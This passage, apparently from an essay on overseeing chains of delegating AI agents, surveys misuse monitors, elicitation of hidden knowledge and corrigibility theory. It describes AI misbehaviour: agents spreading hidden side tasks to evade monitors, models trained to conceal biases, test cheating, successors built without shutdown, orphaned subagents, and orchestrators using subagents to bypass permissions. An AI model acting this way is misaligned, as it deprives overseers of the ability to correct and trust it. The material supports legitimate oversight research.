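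Anthropic says that Claude carried out the tasks without the full context of their malicious purpose. The campaign only partly resembles the hospital example, though, because Anthropic's full report also describes Claude keeping track of an operation for days, sorting stolen data by its value as intelligence, and documenting the whole attack. An instance of Claude that did this work had most of the facts, but it may not have known that the targets had never agreed to a test. Professional testers do many of the same things with permission, so the acts alone did not show whether the work was a crime.

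If overseers had questioned such an instance, an honest one would have said that it was copying private data out of an organisation, but it might have sincerely denied helping criminals. It might have been most useful to ask what evidence it had of the target's permission, since it may have had only the attackers' word. Other instances, each given one narrow task, may have known no more than the hospital's subagents. Anthropic's report includes no transcripts, so outsiders can't tell how common each situation was.

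Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", which suggests that the attackers' accumulated activity exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the full extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims during that time.

A later analysis supports the idea that counting individual steps would not have singled out this group. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The espionage group used 30 recognised attack techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group still received the maximum risk score of 100, and Guru and colleagues say it stood out because of how it had AI chain the steps together. They are developing ways to detect such multistep patterns. The score is weaker evidence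 that anyone could have spotted the group early, because Anthropic designed the score and it includes damage already done. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that this way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

### Can a monitor recognise harm from the whole history?

If the parts look innocent, overseers can have an AI monitor read all of them together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much this helps. They started with 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen requests each (median seven), and 583 harmless tasks split the same way. An AI model played the agent that carried out the requests and also simulated the results of its tool calls. Pramod and colleagues also made a version of each harmful task with harmless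 requests mixed in, to make the pattern harder to see.

Monitors then rated how suspicious each conversation looked as it unfolded, on a scale from 1 to 10. The following results are for monitors that ran on the model Gemma 4, with alarm thresholds that set off false alarms in at most 10% of harmless conversations:

| What the monitor reads and rates | Chance of rating a random harmful conversation above a harmless one | Harmful conversations caught | Harmful conversations with a well-timed first alarm |
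|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 90% | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, rating what the requests add up to | 96% | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, rating the agent's current action | 95% | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a separate step has picked out of the conversation | 95% | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed cases from 22% to 4%, but even the single-message monitor did far better than it could have in the hospital example. One reason is that the parts were often not harmless. In one conversation, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords long before it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The agent also writes each message after reading everything before it, so a single message can reveal the context. A monitor that reads one message from an isolated subagent would get fewer such hints.

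An alarm counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that achieves the overall goal. Most badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. The 17% figure makes one monitor look worse than it is, because that monitor often reacted to the user's request just before the agent acted on it. An early alarm can still prevent harm, but it may also stop an agent that would have refused. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that rate its actions still raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of conversations for most of the models tested.

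False alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The monitor with the 96% catch rate would find about 96 of them, but it could also flag up to 9,990 harmless ones. At that upper limit, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Overseers could set a stricter threshold, but they would miss more of the harm.

The benchmark is also easier than facing a determined attacker. One model wrote all the agents' messages, and Pramod and colleagues say that good results on it are not evidence that a monitor would withstand someone trying to evade it. They cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden side task over a series of code changes. Showing monitors more history did not expose the task. The monitor that did expose it kept a running record of suspicious signs.

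Monitors can also fail because each step is too small to show what the agent is trying to do. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors on agents that operate a computer through low-level actions. In a task that involved secretly transferring files, a monitor given only the actions classified the task as harmless, while one also given the agent's written reasoning classified it as malicious.

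All these methods need access to a history that contains the relevant parts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes "stateful" defences, which keep a user's past requests and the model's responses and block the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. Such a defence would connect three hospital bookings made from one account, even if they went to three separate orchestrators. But the attacker can switch accounts, or use a different company's model for each part so that no single company has the whole history.

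### Does a company know what its employees know?

Courts have faced a similar problem with companies whose employees each know part of what is going on. The First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gave the best-known answer, the "collective knowledge" doctrine, in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports.

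The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and another knew a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would allow a jury to convict it only for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their departments and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee knew everything.

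The doctrine treats facts known separately by a company's employees as if one person knew them all. But the conviction also required intent, and a former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed no report because the man was "a good customer". The jury still acquitted both head tellers whom prosecutors had charged as individuals.

Other judges have refused to find a company guilty by combining what its employees innocently knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, the D.C. Circuit (2010) considered a contractor that had assured the US nuclear regulator it had no conflicts of interest while doing related work for other clients. The trial judge had told the jury to pool every employee's knowledge. The appeals court set aside the fraud verdict because this allowed the jury to find fraud by "piecing together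 scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". With that instruction, the jury could have found that the company lied knowingly even if no employee knew about both the assurance and the conflict, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. But the court added that a company whose structure kept it from learning the truth might still be liable if the evidence showed deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

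An English judge, Patrick Devlin, had reached a similar conclusion in *Armstrong v Strain* (1951). An agent made a false statement without knowing it was false. The person the agent represented knew the true facts but not what the agent was saying. Devlin held that two innocent minds could not add up to a deceitful one. He also distinguished facts "pigeon-holed" in the brain from facts a person is fully conscious of, and held that deceit requires the conscious kind. An orchestrator that has three dates in its context but has never compared them is in something like the pigeon-holed state.

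Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that US courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew but have generally refused to turn innocent knowledge into criminal intent. They work for a law firm and openly welcome limits on corporate liability, but their reading fits both American rulings. They also report that in 2025 a senior Justice Department official told prosecutors of foreign bribery to focus on individual misconduct instead of "collective knowledge theories".

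If three employees had made the hospital bookings, the First Circuit's approach would allow a jury to find that the hospital knew the theatres would lose power. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would require the jury to find that some employee knew, or that the hospital had recklessly or deliberately avoided finding out. Both approaches assign blame after the event, so neither puts the three dates in front of one person before Saturday. But the threat of liability, including liability without knowledge, may give the hospital a reason to have someone compare them.

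## Does it help to question every system in the chain?

Overseers could question all three subagents through reporters and compare the dates of the hospital bookings themselves. They would see that the generator and the mains supply would both be off during Saturday's operations. No subagent would need to know about the danger, because the overseers would gain the subagents' distributed knowledge by combining their answers.

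To do this for a whole delegation chain, the overseers need:

- access to each delegate's internal computation, or some substitute for it
- a reporter that works on each delegate
- a chance to ask questions before the harm happens
- a person or model that combines the answers

Questions are hard to time because delegates make many of their choices as they work. Before the subagent that deleted the backup started its task, it had no deletion to report, and by the time it sent its report, the backup was gone. Overseers would have had to pause it partway through, for example before any step it couldn't undo.

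Each hospital subagent would honestly answer "probably not" if asked about danger to patients, so overseers learn more by asking what each has changed and when. But those answers are longer and harder to combine. If twenty subagents report ten facts each, the 200 facts form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Nobody can check every group, so whoever combines the answers must judge which facts could matter together.

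### An overseer that knows what its helpers know

Before the ELK report, Christiano worked on a version of this problem called "informed oversight". An overseer that rates an agent's proposed actions should know everything the agent knows about how good they are. Otherwise the agent may learn to choose actions that only look good, as in the SmartVault example.

If the overseer does know as much as the agent, there is a short argument that the agent's choices are safe. Suppose the agent always picks the action the overseer will rate higher, and it picks action *a* over action *b*. Then the overseer expects *a* to turn out better, and the agent knows nothing that should change the overseer's mind. So anyone who trusts the overseer's judgment can trust the choice.

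Christiano tried to make this requirement precise in *Towards formalizing universality*, which defines a property called ascription universality. Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, treats it as a formal version of honesty, in which a system's stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of working out what it believes. For an overseer and a helper, the definition works as follows:

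1. Ask the overseer questions, and take its answers as its beliefs.
2. Consider every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the helper. One way is to ask it. Another is to assume that it is trying to achieve something, such as winning at chess, and infer what it must believe from its moves. The method of attribution must not do the hard thinking itself.
3. Check that a judge who learned about both sets of beliefs would always side with the overseer.

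In symbols, let *E* be the judge's expectations, *E*₁ the overseer's and *E*₂ those attributed to the helper. For every bounded quantity *X* and every sufficiently simple fact *F* about *E*₁ and *E*₂, the definition requires

*E*[*X* | *F*] = *E*[*E*₁[*X*] | *F*].

Suppose the judge is estimating the chance that the subagent has deleted the backup. The judge learns that the overseer's estimate is 10%, while the subagent's behaviour implies an estimate of 90%. The overseer passes the test only if the judge still settles on 10%. A move towards 90% would suggest that the subagent has information the overseer lacks.

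No fixed overseer could pass this test for every possible helper, so Christiano lets the overseer's power grow with the helper's and hopes the overseer needs to be only slightly more powerful. The overseer may also get hints from examining the helper, for instance by reading a neural network's weights and activations throughout training.

The definition covers delegation because the helper can be any computation, or any part of one, including a subagent or a tool. An overseer that passed the test for the email tool's code would know that the tool copied every message, even though the tool has no mind in any ordinary sense. In Christiano's example, a helper proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor, and the overseer knows about the backdoor if it would work.

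Christiano also considers a process *f* that designs another process *g*. If *f* has good reason to think that *g* will work, the overseer will know that reason too and can start from it to understand *g*. Overseers could follow a chain of delegation one link at a time in this way, and Christiano was "tentatively optimistic" about this case. But they would have to study *g* as well as *f*. In Shimi's example of the child AI, learning everything the parent knows would not reveal where the diamond went.

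It is less clear whether the definition covers the hospital example. The three subagents form one computation, and it seems reasonable to attribute beliefs to it by pooling their dates, because comparing three dates is easy. But if an expert needed a month to see how the facts fit together, the hard reasoning would happen in the process of attributing beliefs rather than in the computation itself. An overseer could then meet the definition and still miss the danger.

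### Why such an overseer is hard to build

Christiano suggests several candidates, including a debate between AI systems that can refer to the training data, and thinks that none of the practical ones would be universal without further ideas. The main worry is computations that work for reasons nobody understands. Suppose a training process searches through a vast number of programs and keeps one that predicts well. The program's record is a good reason to trust its conclusions, so the overseer can't ignore them. But the overseer may not know what the program's internal quantities stand for. For instance, if the program simulates a room atom by atom, the overseer has to work out from the atoms what the people in the room are doing.

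The test also depends on who is judging, because the overseer fails if the judge knows a fact that the overseer doesn't. A company's engineers might be satisfied with an overseer that a customer would reject because the customer knows which folder holds the only backup.

An overseer that passes the test can still be wrong. A helper might be right by luck after making an assumption that the overseer has good reason to reject. An orchestrator could make such luck more likely by running many subagents and keeping whichever one gets past the overseer. Christiano proposes applying the test to the whole process, including the selection, so overseers would also need to see the discarded subagents.

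### How well does elicitation work on one model?

Current methods are far from working in every case, but some of them recover a good deal of hidden knowledge. Researchers usually test a method by training a model to hide something, so that they know the right answer, and then checking whether the method can find it.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used a version of the model Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit fictional biases in how its answers were scored. For instance, it believed that the scoring favoured answers that mention countries' populations. It had also learned never to admit this. Dietz and colleagues added an "honest persona", a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model answers a user. Afterwards the persona switches on and reviews the answer, with access to the model's internal computation. They compared it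 with two other reviewers:

| Reviewer | Answers exploiting a bias that it flagged | Normal answers that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the same answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The comparison with the ordinary model probably overstates how much the persona gained from access to the model's internals, because the ordinary model had no training as a reviewer. The figures also come from the best of several wordings of the request. But many of the persona's reviews named the fictional biases, which someone reading only the answers could not have known about.

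In a separate test on a smaller model, Dietz and colleagues compared this method with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. On kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data, the persona was right 90.6% of the time and the probes 81.0%. The persona did badly at spotting made-up statistics unless its training data included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case it has no knowledge of the falsehood to elicit.

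*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to answer a request and then write a separate report on whether it followed each instruction. A second model scores the report for honesty alone, and an admission never lowers the score of the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the model failed to confess a larger share of its actual violations.

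Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate concealment but offers little help with delegation, because an orchestrator cannot confess that its subagent deleted a backup if it does not know. Questions can also be too narrow. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model might answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

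Results are worse when overseers don't know what kind of secret to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. When the investigator used ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings for a text, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the models' internals helped with some models but did worse than this overall. For the models that were hardest to investigate, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

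How well overseers can read a model's internals may depend on when they do it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can refuse to discuss a secret without using the secret in its computation, so a probe applied during the refusal would not detect it. This suggests that overseers should record a delegate's activations while it works, as well as when they question it. A cruder method often worked better. The experimenters wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This recovered the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. It was much less effective in the third, where the model had learned to hint at a word without saying it.

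Overseers might also train one model to read another. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a model to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. It could recover information that fine-tuning had put into the other model, such as biographical facts, even though it had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that extra training of the kind needed to make a specialist reader for each delegate can make the reader miss particular concepts.

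These success rates may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. Most experiments used smaller, openly available models with secrets that researchers had trained into them. Both Cywiński and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that secrets that arise on their own may be harder to find, because they could be spread more widely through the model.

### Why feedback cannot guarantee an honest reporter

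A theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 shows that training the reporters for longer on better feedback would not guarantee that they are reliable. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. They also prove that an agent with enough information and ability gives true answers whenever it is honest. Developers may therefore be tempted to reward true answers and hope that honesty follows.

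In their example, an AI learns to say whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. The AI could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies get a perfect score in training. They give different answers only later, when the AI sees code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in at least one situation outside it. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. Such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, a general version of the human simulator. A companion theorem covers evaluators whose training feedback contains mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. In that case, every agent that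 performs optimally is dishonest, because it must copy the mistakes to get the highest score.

This leaves developers with two ways forward. One is to find training methods that do favour honest agents. Barak and colleagues argue that confessions may work this way, because telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time and an honest one would convince it more often, honesty earns the higher reward. In one experiment, they trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to trick the judge in its main answers, but its confessions grew more accurate and eventually admitted nearly all its failures. This is some evidence that confessions can reveal misbehaviour that a model knows about and can easily demonstrate. It is weaker evidence for consequences that are hard to explain, where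 the model could find it easier to simulate the evaluator than to translate what it knows.

The other way, which the theorem does not cover, is to give feedback on the model's internal computation as well as its behaviour. But these methods have their own difficulties. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ways to train an honest reporter and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of the proposals by the counterexamples they face.

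One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations, in the hope that honest answers would be the most useful. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The second AI could learn to read this code even if the answers were false. Overseers could face the same problem if they trained many reporters together with the model that combines their answers. The counterexamples show only how each proposal could fail in the worst case, and some rely on quite pessimistic assumptions.

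### From one model to many

Each of these elicitation experiments questioned one model about its own secrets or conduct. None tested whether questioning every model in a working chain would reveal a harm the chain had caused, so any estimate for a chain is an extrapolation.

Questioning many systems helps most when several of them know the same thing. Suppose ten agents all know about an attack, and overseers have a 22% chance of getting each one to reveal it, as with the hardest models in *AuditBench*. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent reveals the attack is 1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92%. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents could have revealed it. However, copies of the same model are likely to fail in similar ways, so the true chance could be much lower.

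When each agent holds a different piece of the information, the overseers need every piece. If a reporter independently reveals each of the three hospital bookings 90% of the time, it will reveal all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

Questioning more systems also produces more false alarms. The honest persona passed 95.3% of normal answers. If the error rate were the same and errors were independent, overseers who questioned twenty innocent subagents would get at least one false alarm about 62% of the time (1 − 0.953²⁰ ≈ 0.62). Investigating each alarm would use up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

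Whoever combines the answers can also fail to see what they mean together. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI investigator often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. A tool that reads a model's internals found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A model that received all three hospital dates could make a similar mistake, so overseers would do well to test the combiner separately on cases with a planted danger.

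### Delegates that overseers cannot probe

Overseers cannot read the internals of some systems that a model delegates to. An AI agent that books a flight through a travel company's agent can see the other model's messages but not its weights or activations. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that even outside auditors who test models before release generally see only inputs and outputs.

Being unable to read a model's internals matters less than it might seem, because the best tools in *AuditBench* did not read them. But those tools needed unusual permissions, such as permission to write the beginning of the model's reply, and a travel company may not give these to customers. Customers may then have only ordinary conversation, which succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

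The travel company could instead question its own model and pass the answers on to the customer. If the model were trained to confess, this would take only one more message after each job. The customer would have to trust the company to report an embarrassing answer, unless both relied on an independent auditor with access to the model.

Ordinary software can't answer questions, but overseers can often learn more about it than about a model. They can read its code, or have a model read it. They can also run it in an isolated copy of the system and record which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. Sending a test message this way with version 1.0.16 of the email tool could have revealed the extra recipient. Overseers would have to repeat the test for every new version, and a malicious program might behave well whenever it detects a test. If the program runs on another company's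 server, overseers can't read or isolate it, so they have to rely on evidence of who made it and whether it has changed, which a later section covers.

Someone who oversees people is in the position of an employer who can't watch an employee all day. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, and *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* compares it with the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Economists measure the loss to the employer (the principal) as "agency rents", roughly the extra benefits the employee (the agent) can extract because the principal can't fully observe or control the work.

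Without a reporter, people usually rely on incentives and inspection. A client who sends confidential papers by courier could pay a bonus for good service over many deliveries, so that the courier has something to lose. The client could also ask what happened on the way and promise not to punish an honest admission, much as OpenAI does with confessions. These measures make the courier less likely to photograph the papers or lie about it, but the client still wouldn't know whether it happened. A seal that breaks when someone opens the envelope would at least show whether the courier had the opportunity to photograph them.

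## Can a model be built to delegate safely?

Overseers who can't question a delegate may still be able to rely on the model that chose it. A well-designed model might delegate only to systems it has good reason to trust, tell them what they must not do, and stop them if something goes wrong. The commenter on Shimi's post hoped for something similar when asking why a safe parent would not make its child safe. Researchers have tried to specify such a model mathematically, and developers now include rules for delegation in the documents that describe how their models should behave.

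### Successors that accept correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Most goals give a capable agent a reason to resist, because it can't pursue its present goal once people have switched it off or given it a new one. An agent could get around its off switch by building a second agent that has no switch and would carry on after people shut down the first. The paper therefore requires a corrigible agent to create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

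They study a simple case in which the programmers have a shutdown button. They look for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, whose average score the agent tries to maximise) that would make the agent behave as follows:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It does not try to get the button pressed.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
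5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Their main candidate is a technique called utility indifference, which comes from Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors. The agent has a normal utility function *U*ₙ and a shutdown function *U*ₛ that rewards a safe shutdown. If nobody presses the button, the agent's score is *U*ₙ. If someone does, its score is *U*ₛ plus an adjustment that depends on its earlier action *a*:

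*f*(*a*) = *E*[*U*ₙ | not pressed; *a*] − *E*[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*].

The adjustment makes the expected score the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent won't give up anything just to make a press more or less likely. The agent still shuts down on command, because by then the adjustment is fixed and only *U*ₛ depends on what it does next.

But the adjustment also removes any reason to make successors obey the button. In the example that Soares and colleagues use, an agent writes the software that will control heavy machinery on a building site. Say that including a stop command costs one point of normal utility, and that a shutdown in which the machines keep running scores −1,000:

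| | Software with a stop command | Software without one |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score before the adjustment | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment | +99 | +1,100 |
| Score if someone presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop command to gain a single point. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how small the gain or how large the shutdown penalty. The agent knows that the machines won't stop, so an honest reporter could warn the overseers.

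Soares and colleagues consider a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons an unsatisfactory fix, because the agent keeps its original incentive and gains a reason to search for loopholes. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The fourth requirement also conflicts with the fifth, so it is unclear how much effort the agent should put into keeping its successors obedient. An agent that put their obedience above everything else might waste its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found that researchers had made little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

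Today's orchestrators have an advantage over the agent on the building site because they usually delegate to copies of themselves or to other existing models. A copy has the same weights as its parent, so if the parent accepts correction, the copy probably will too. To get a capable subagent that resists shutdown, the parent would probably have to train one. People could watch for such training, and the parent would have its own trouble making the new model do what it wanted.

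However, a copy that is willing to stop must still receive the order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", delegates that keep running after someone terminates their supervisor, even though they might all be willing to stop if told to.

### A penalty that rewards building a subagent

Designers could instead limit how much an agent changes the world, without listing every harm in advance. This is attractive for delegation, where the harm is often something nobody thought to ask about. One version, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve various other goals. Taking control of a company's servers would let an agent do many new things, so the penalty would apply even if nobody had forbidden that act.

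Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can get around such a penalty by building a subagent. In the main example, a robot on a grid of squares gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and the reward shrinks by a factor *γ* each turn. The designers measure the robot's power by how soon it could reach a red button. If it could get there in *d* turns, its power is *γ*ᵈ. The robot starts eight turns from the red button and is penalized whenever its power rises above *γ*⁸, so it must stay at least eight turns away to avoid the penalty.

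The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. To avoid the penalty, the robot must take a corridor that takes 28 turns to walk. A subagent could take the short route in nine. If *γ* is 0.95, the robot earns 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24 by walking the corridor. If it spends five turns building a subagent and sends that instead, it earns 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49. The robot earns more by sending a subagent as long as building it takes fewer than 19 turns.

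The subagent can pass beside the red button without a penalty because the formula measures only the first robot's power, and the first robot is still eight turns away. The subagent avoids the penalty only if the first robot has no control over it. If the first robot could order the subagent to press the red button, it could get the button pressed in one turn, and its power would jump to 0.95. The penalty therefore favours subagents that the first robot can't command, which is the opposite of what overseers want.

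In this version the subagent still has some limits. If the subagent were on its way to press the red button, the first robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, so the first robot's power would rise. The designers wanted to stop the robot from gaining the power to press the button, but the penalty now prevents only the pressing.

The subagent has more freedom if designers compare each of the first robot's actions with doing nothing on that turn. The first robot programs the subagent to stand still for two turns and then act freely. Switching the subagent on doesn't affect how soon the first robot could reach the red button, so there is no penalty. From then on the first robot does nothing, which by definition carries no penalty, whatever the subagent does.

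### Can designers repair the penalty?

Designers could also count the subagent's power, but the formula would then need a way to recognise subagents. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a boulder that the robot rolls past the red button. The boulder can't turn towards the button because of its momentum, and a subagent with a fixed program can't either. Designers could avoid this problem by penalising any increase in *anyone's* ability to press the button, but the agent might then have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

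Penalising losses of power as well as gains works better. If the robot hands over its only pair of legs, it can no longer reach the red button itself. It avoids a penalty for this only if the subagent would go there on command, so the penalty now favours an obedient subagent. But Armstrong finds that the robot could satisfy both penalties with a subagent that obeys but takes exactly eight turns to do so. A realistic penalty would cover many goals at once, which would make it much harder to keep the robot's power over all of them constant. Armstrong answers that a more capable agent would also have more ways to do this, and would only need to reduce the penalty.

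The agent can also exploit the loophole without a subagent. The penalty is based on what the agent *could* do later, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. If the robot could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could go straight past the red button without a penalty. A ban on building subagents would not prevent this.

All of this concerns ideal planners in tiny invented worlds, so it is not evidence that language models would behave the same way. But a simpler version of the problem could occur in real systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that lacks permission to do something and launches a subagent to do it. An orchestrator that is not allowed to delete files could get a subagent to delete them and truthfully say it had deleted nothing itself. To prevent this, the rule must also cover deletions that the orchestrator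 causes through its subagents, and the orchestrator can follow that rule only if it has some idea of what they will do.

### Robust delegation

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who studied the theory of agents at MIRI, call the general problem of handing one's goals to a more capable successor "robust delegation". They write about embedded agents, which are part of the world they act in and much smaller than it. An embedded agent can't think everything through in advance, so it often has a reason to build something smarter than itself or to become smarter. It then has to make sure that the successor will pursue the original goals, even though it can't foresee what the successor will do, a limitation known as Vingean uncertainty.

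A successor that sincerely wants to help the original agent still faces difficulties. The original agent may have described its goals badly, or it may think about the world using concepts that turn out to be wrong. The original agent may also be easy to manipulate, so its approval is weak evidence that the successor is doing the right thing.

Demski and Garrabrant connect this problem with Goodhart's law, according to which a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it to make choices. An orchestrator might test many subagents and pick the one with the best score. If half the variance in scores comes from ability and half from luck, and both follow a bell curve, a subagent that scores 20 points above the mean has an expected ability only 10 points above it. The orchestrator has still made a good choice, but it overestimates the subagent's ability. If some candidates can recognise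 the test and behave well only while it lasts, even a well-intentioned orchestrator may end up selecting for that skill.

### When is it rational to delegate?

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a person, the principal, should let an agent decide on her behalf. The answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its "reach", meaning the decisions and options open to it. The principal may be uncertain about all three.

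Aligned values are not enough even in the simplest case, in which the agent wants exactly what the principal wants and faces the same decisions. Kevin Dorst and colleagues had proved in 2021 that she should let such an agent make *any* decision for her only if she "totally trusts" its beliefs. If *E* is her expectation and *E*ₐ is the agent's, total trust means that for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

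*E*[*X* | *E*ₐ[*X*] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

If she learned that the agent expected a plan to be worth at least 100, she would have to expect at least that much too. An orchestrator that knows which folder holds the only backup can't have this kind of trust in a subagent that doesn't know. If the orchestrator learned that the subagent thought deleting the folder was worthwhile, it would still expect a disaster.

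If the agent's values may differ from hers, the condition is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should hand over every possible decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and desires would align her preferences with the agent's. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, the principal will be offered a bet on rain and has no idea whether it will rain. The agent's forecasts are too cautious, never above 60% or below 40%, but they are always on the right side of 50%. She should let the agent decide whether to take the bet, whatever the price, although she would sometimes disagree with its choice if she knew its forecast.

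Another example shows how misalignment can outweigh the benefit of an agent's extra knowledge. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she averages 2 points. Bob knows one of the two numbers that are not in the box. If he wants what Alice wants, she averages 2.33 points by letting him choose. But in the example, Bob is equally likely to value opening the box 4 points more or 3 points less than Alice would if she knew what he knows. She then averages about 1.92 points by letting him choose, so she should choose for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they score the example differently and report a wider gap between the two options. This is partly because their total leaves out two of Bob's successful openings.

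An agent's reach, meaning what it is able to do, can matter more than its beliefs or values. In their third example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also choose from two extra boxes, both good ones. He averages 1.9 points, compared with 0.67 for Alice. Extra reach can also do damage. Suppose a user could clear old files from one folder by hand, for a result worth 10. A subagent with access to the whole server could achieve 30, but with a 2% chance of deleting records worth 2,000. Delegating is then worth 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 2,000 = −10.6 on average, even if the subagent wants exactly what the user wants and would only delete the records by mistake.

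To use the model, a principal has to estimate the agent's accuracy, values and reach. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn these by delegating repeatedly and seeing the results, which worked in their early simulations. They add that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high. Trial and error also requires her to see the true results. An orchestrator that sees only returned reports would learn which delegates send good reports, and it would have rated the email tool that copied every message very highly. The model also assumes that both parties are ideally rational, which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true of neural networks.

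### What developers ask of orchestrators

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, briefly covers subagents. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, from everyone else. A principal can be a user or an operator, such as a business that builds a product with Claude. When Claude directs subagents, it "is acting as an operator and/or user for each of the Claude subagents". A subagent should therefore trust the Claude directing it roughly as an employee trusts a manager, but may refuse to do something seriously wrong.

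The orchestrator should treat what its subagents return as "conversational inputs rather than as instructions from a principal". This stops a subagent from taking charge of the model that started it. To judge whether a report is true, the orchestrator has only the general advice to use good judgment and be sceptical of unreliable sources. Anthropic says it will probably give more detailed guidance on work with multiple AI systems.

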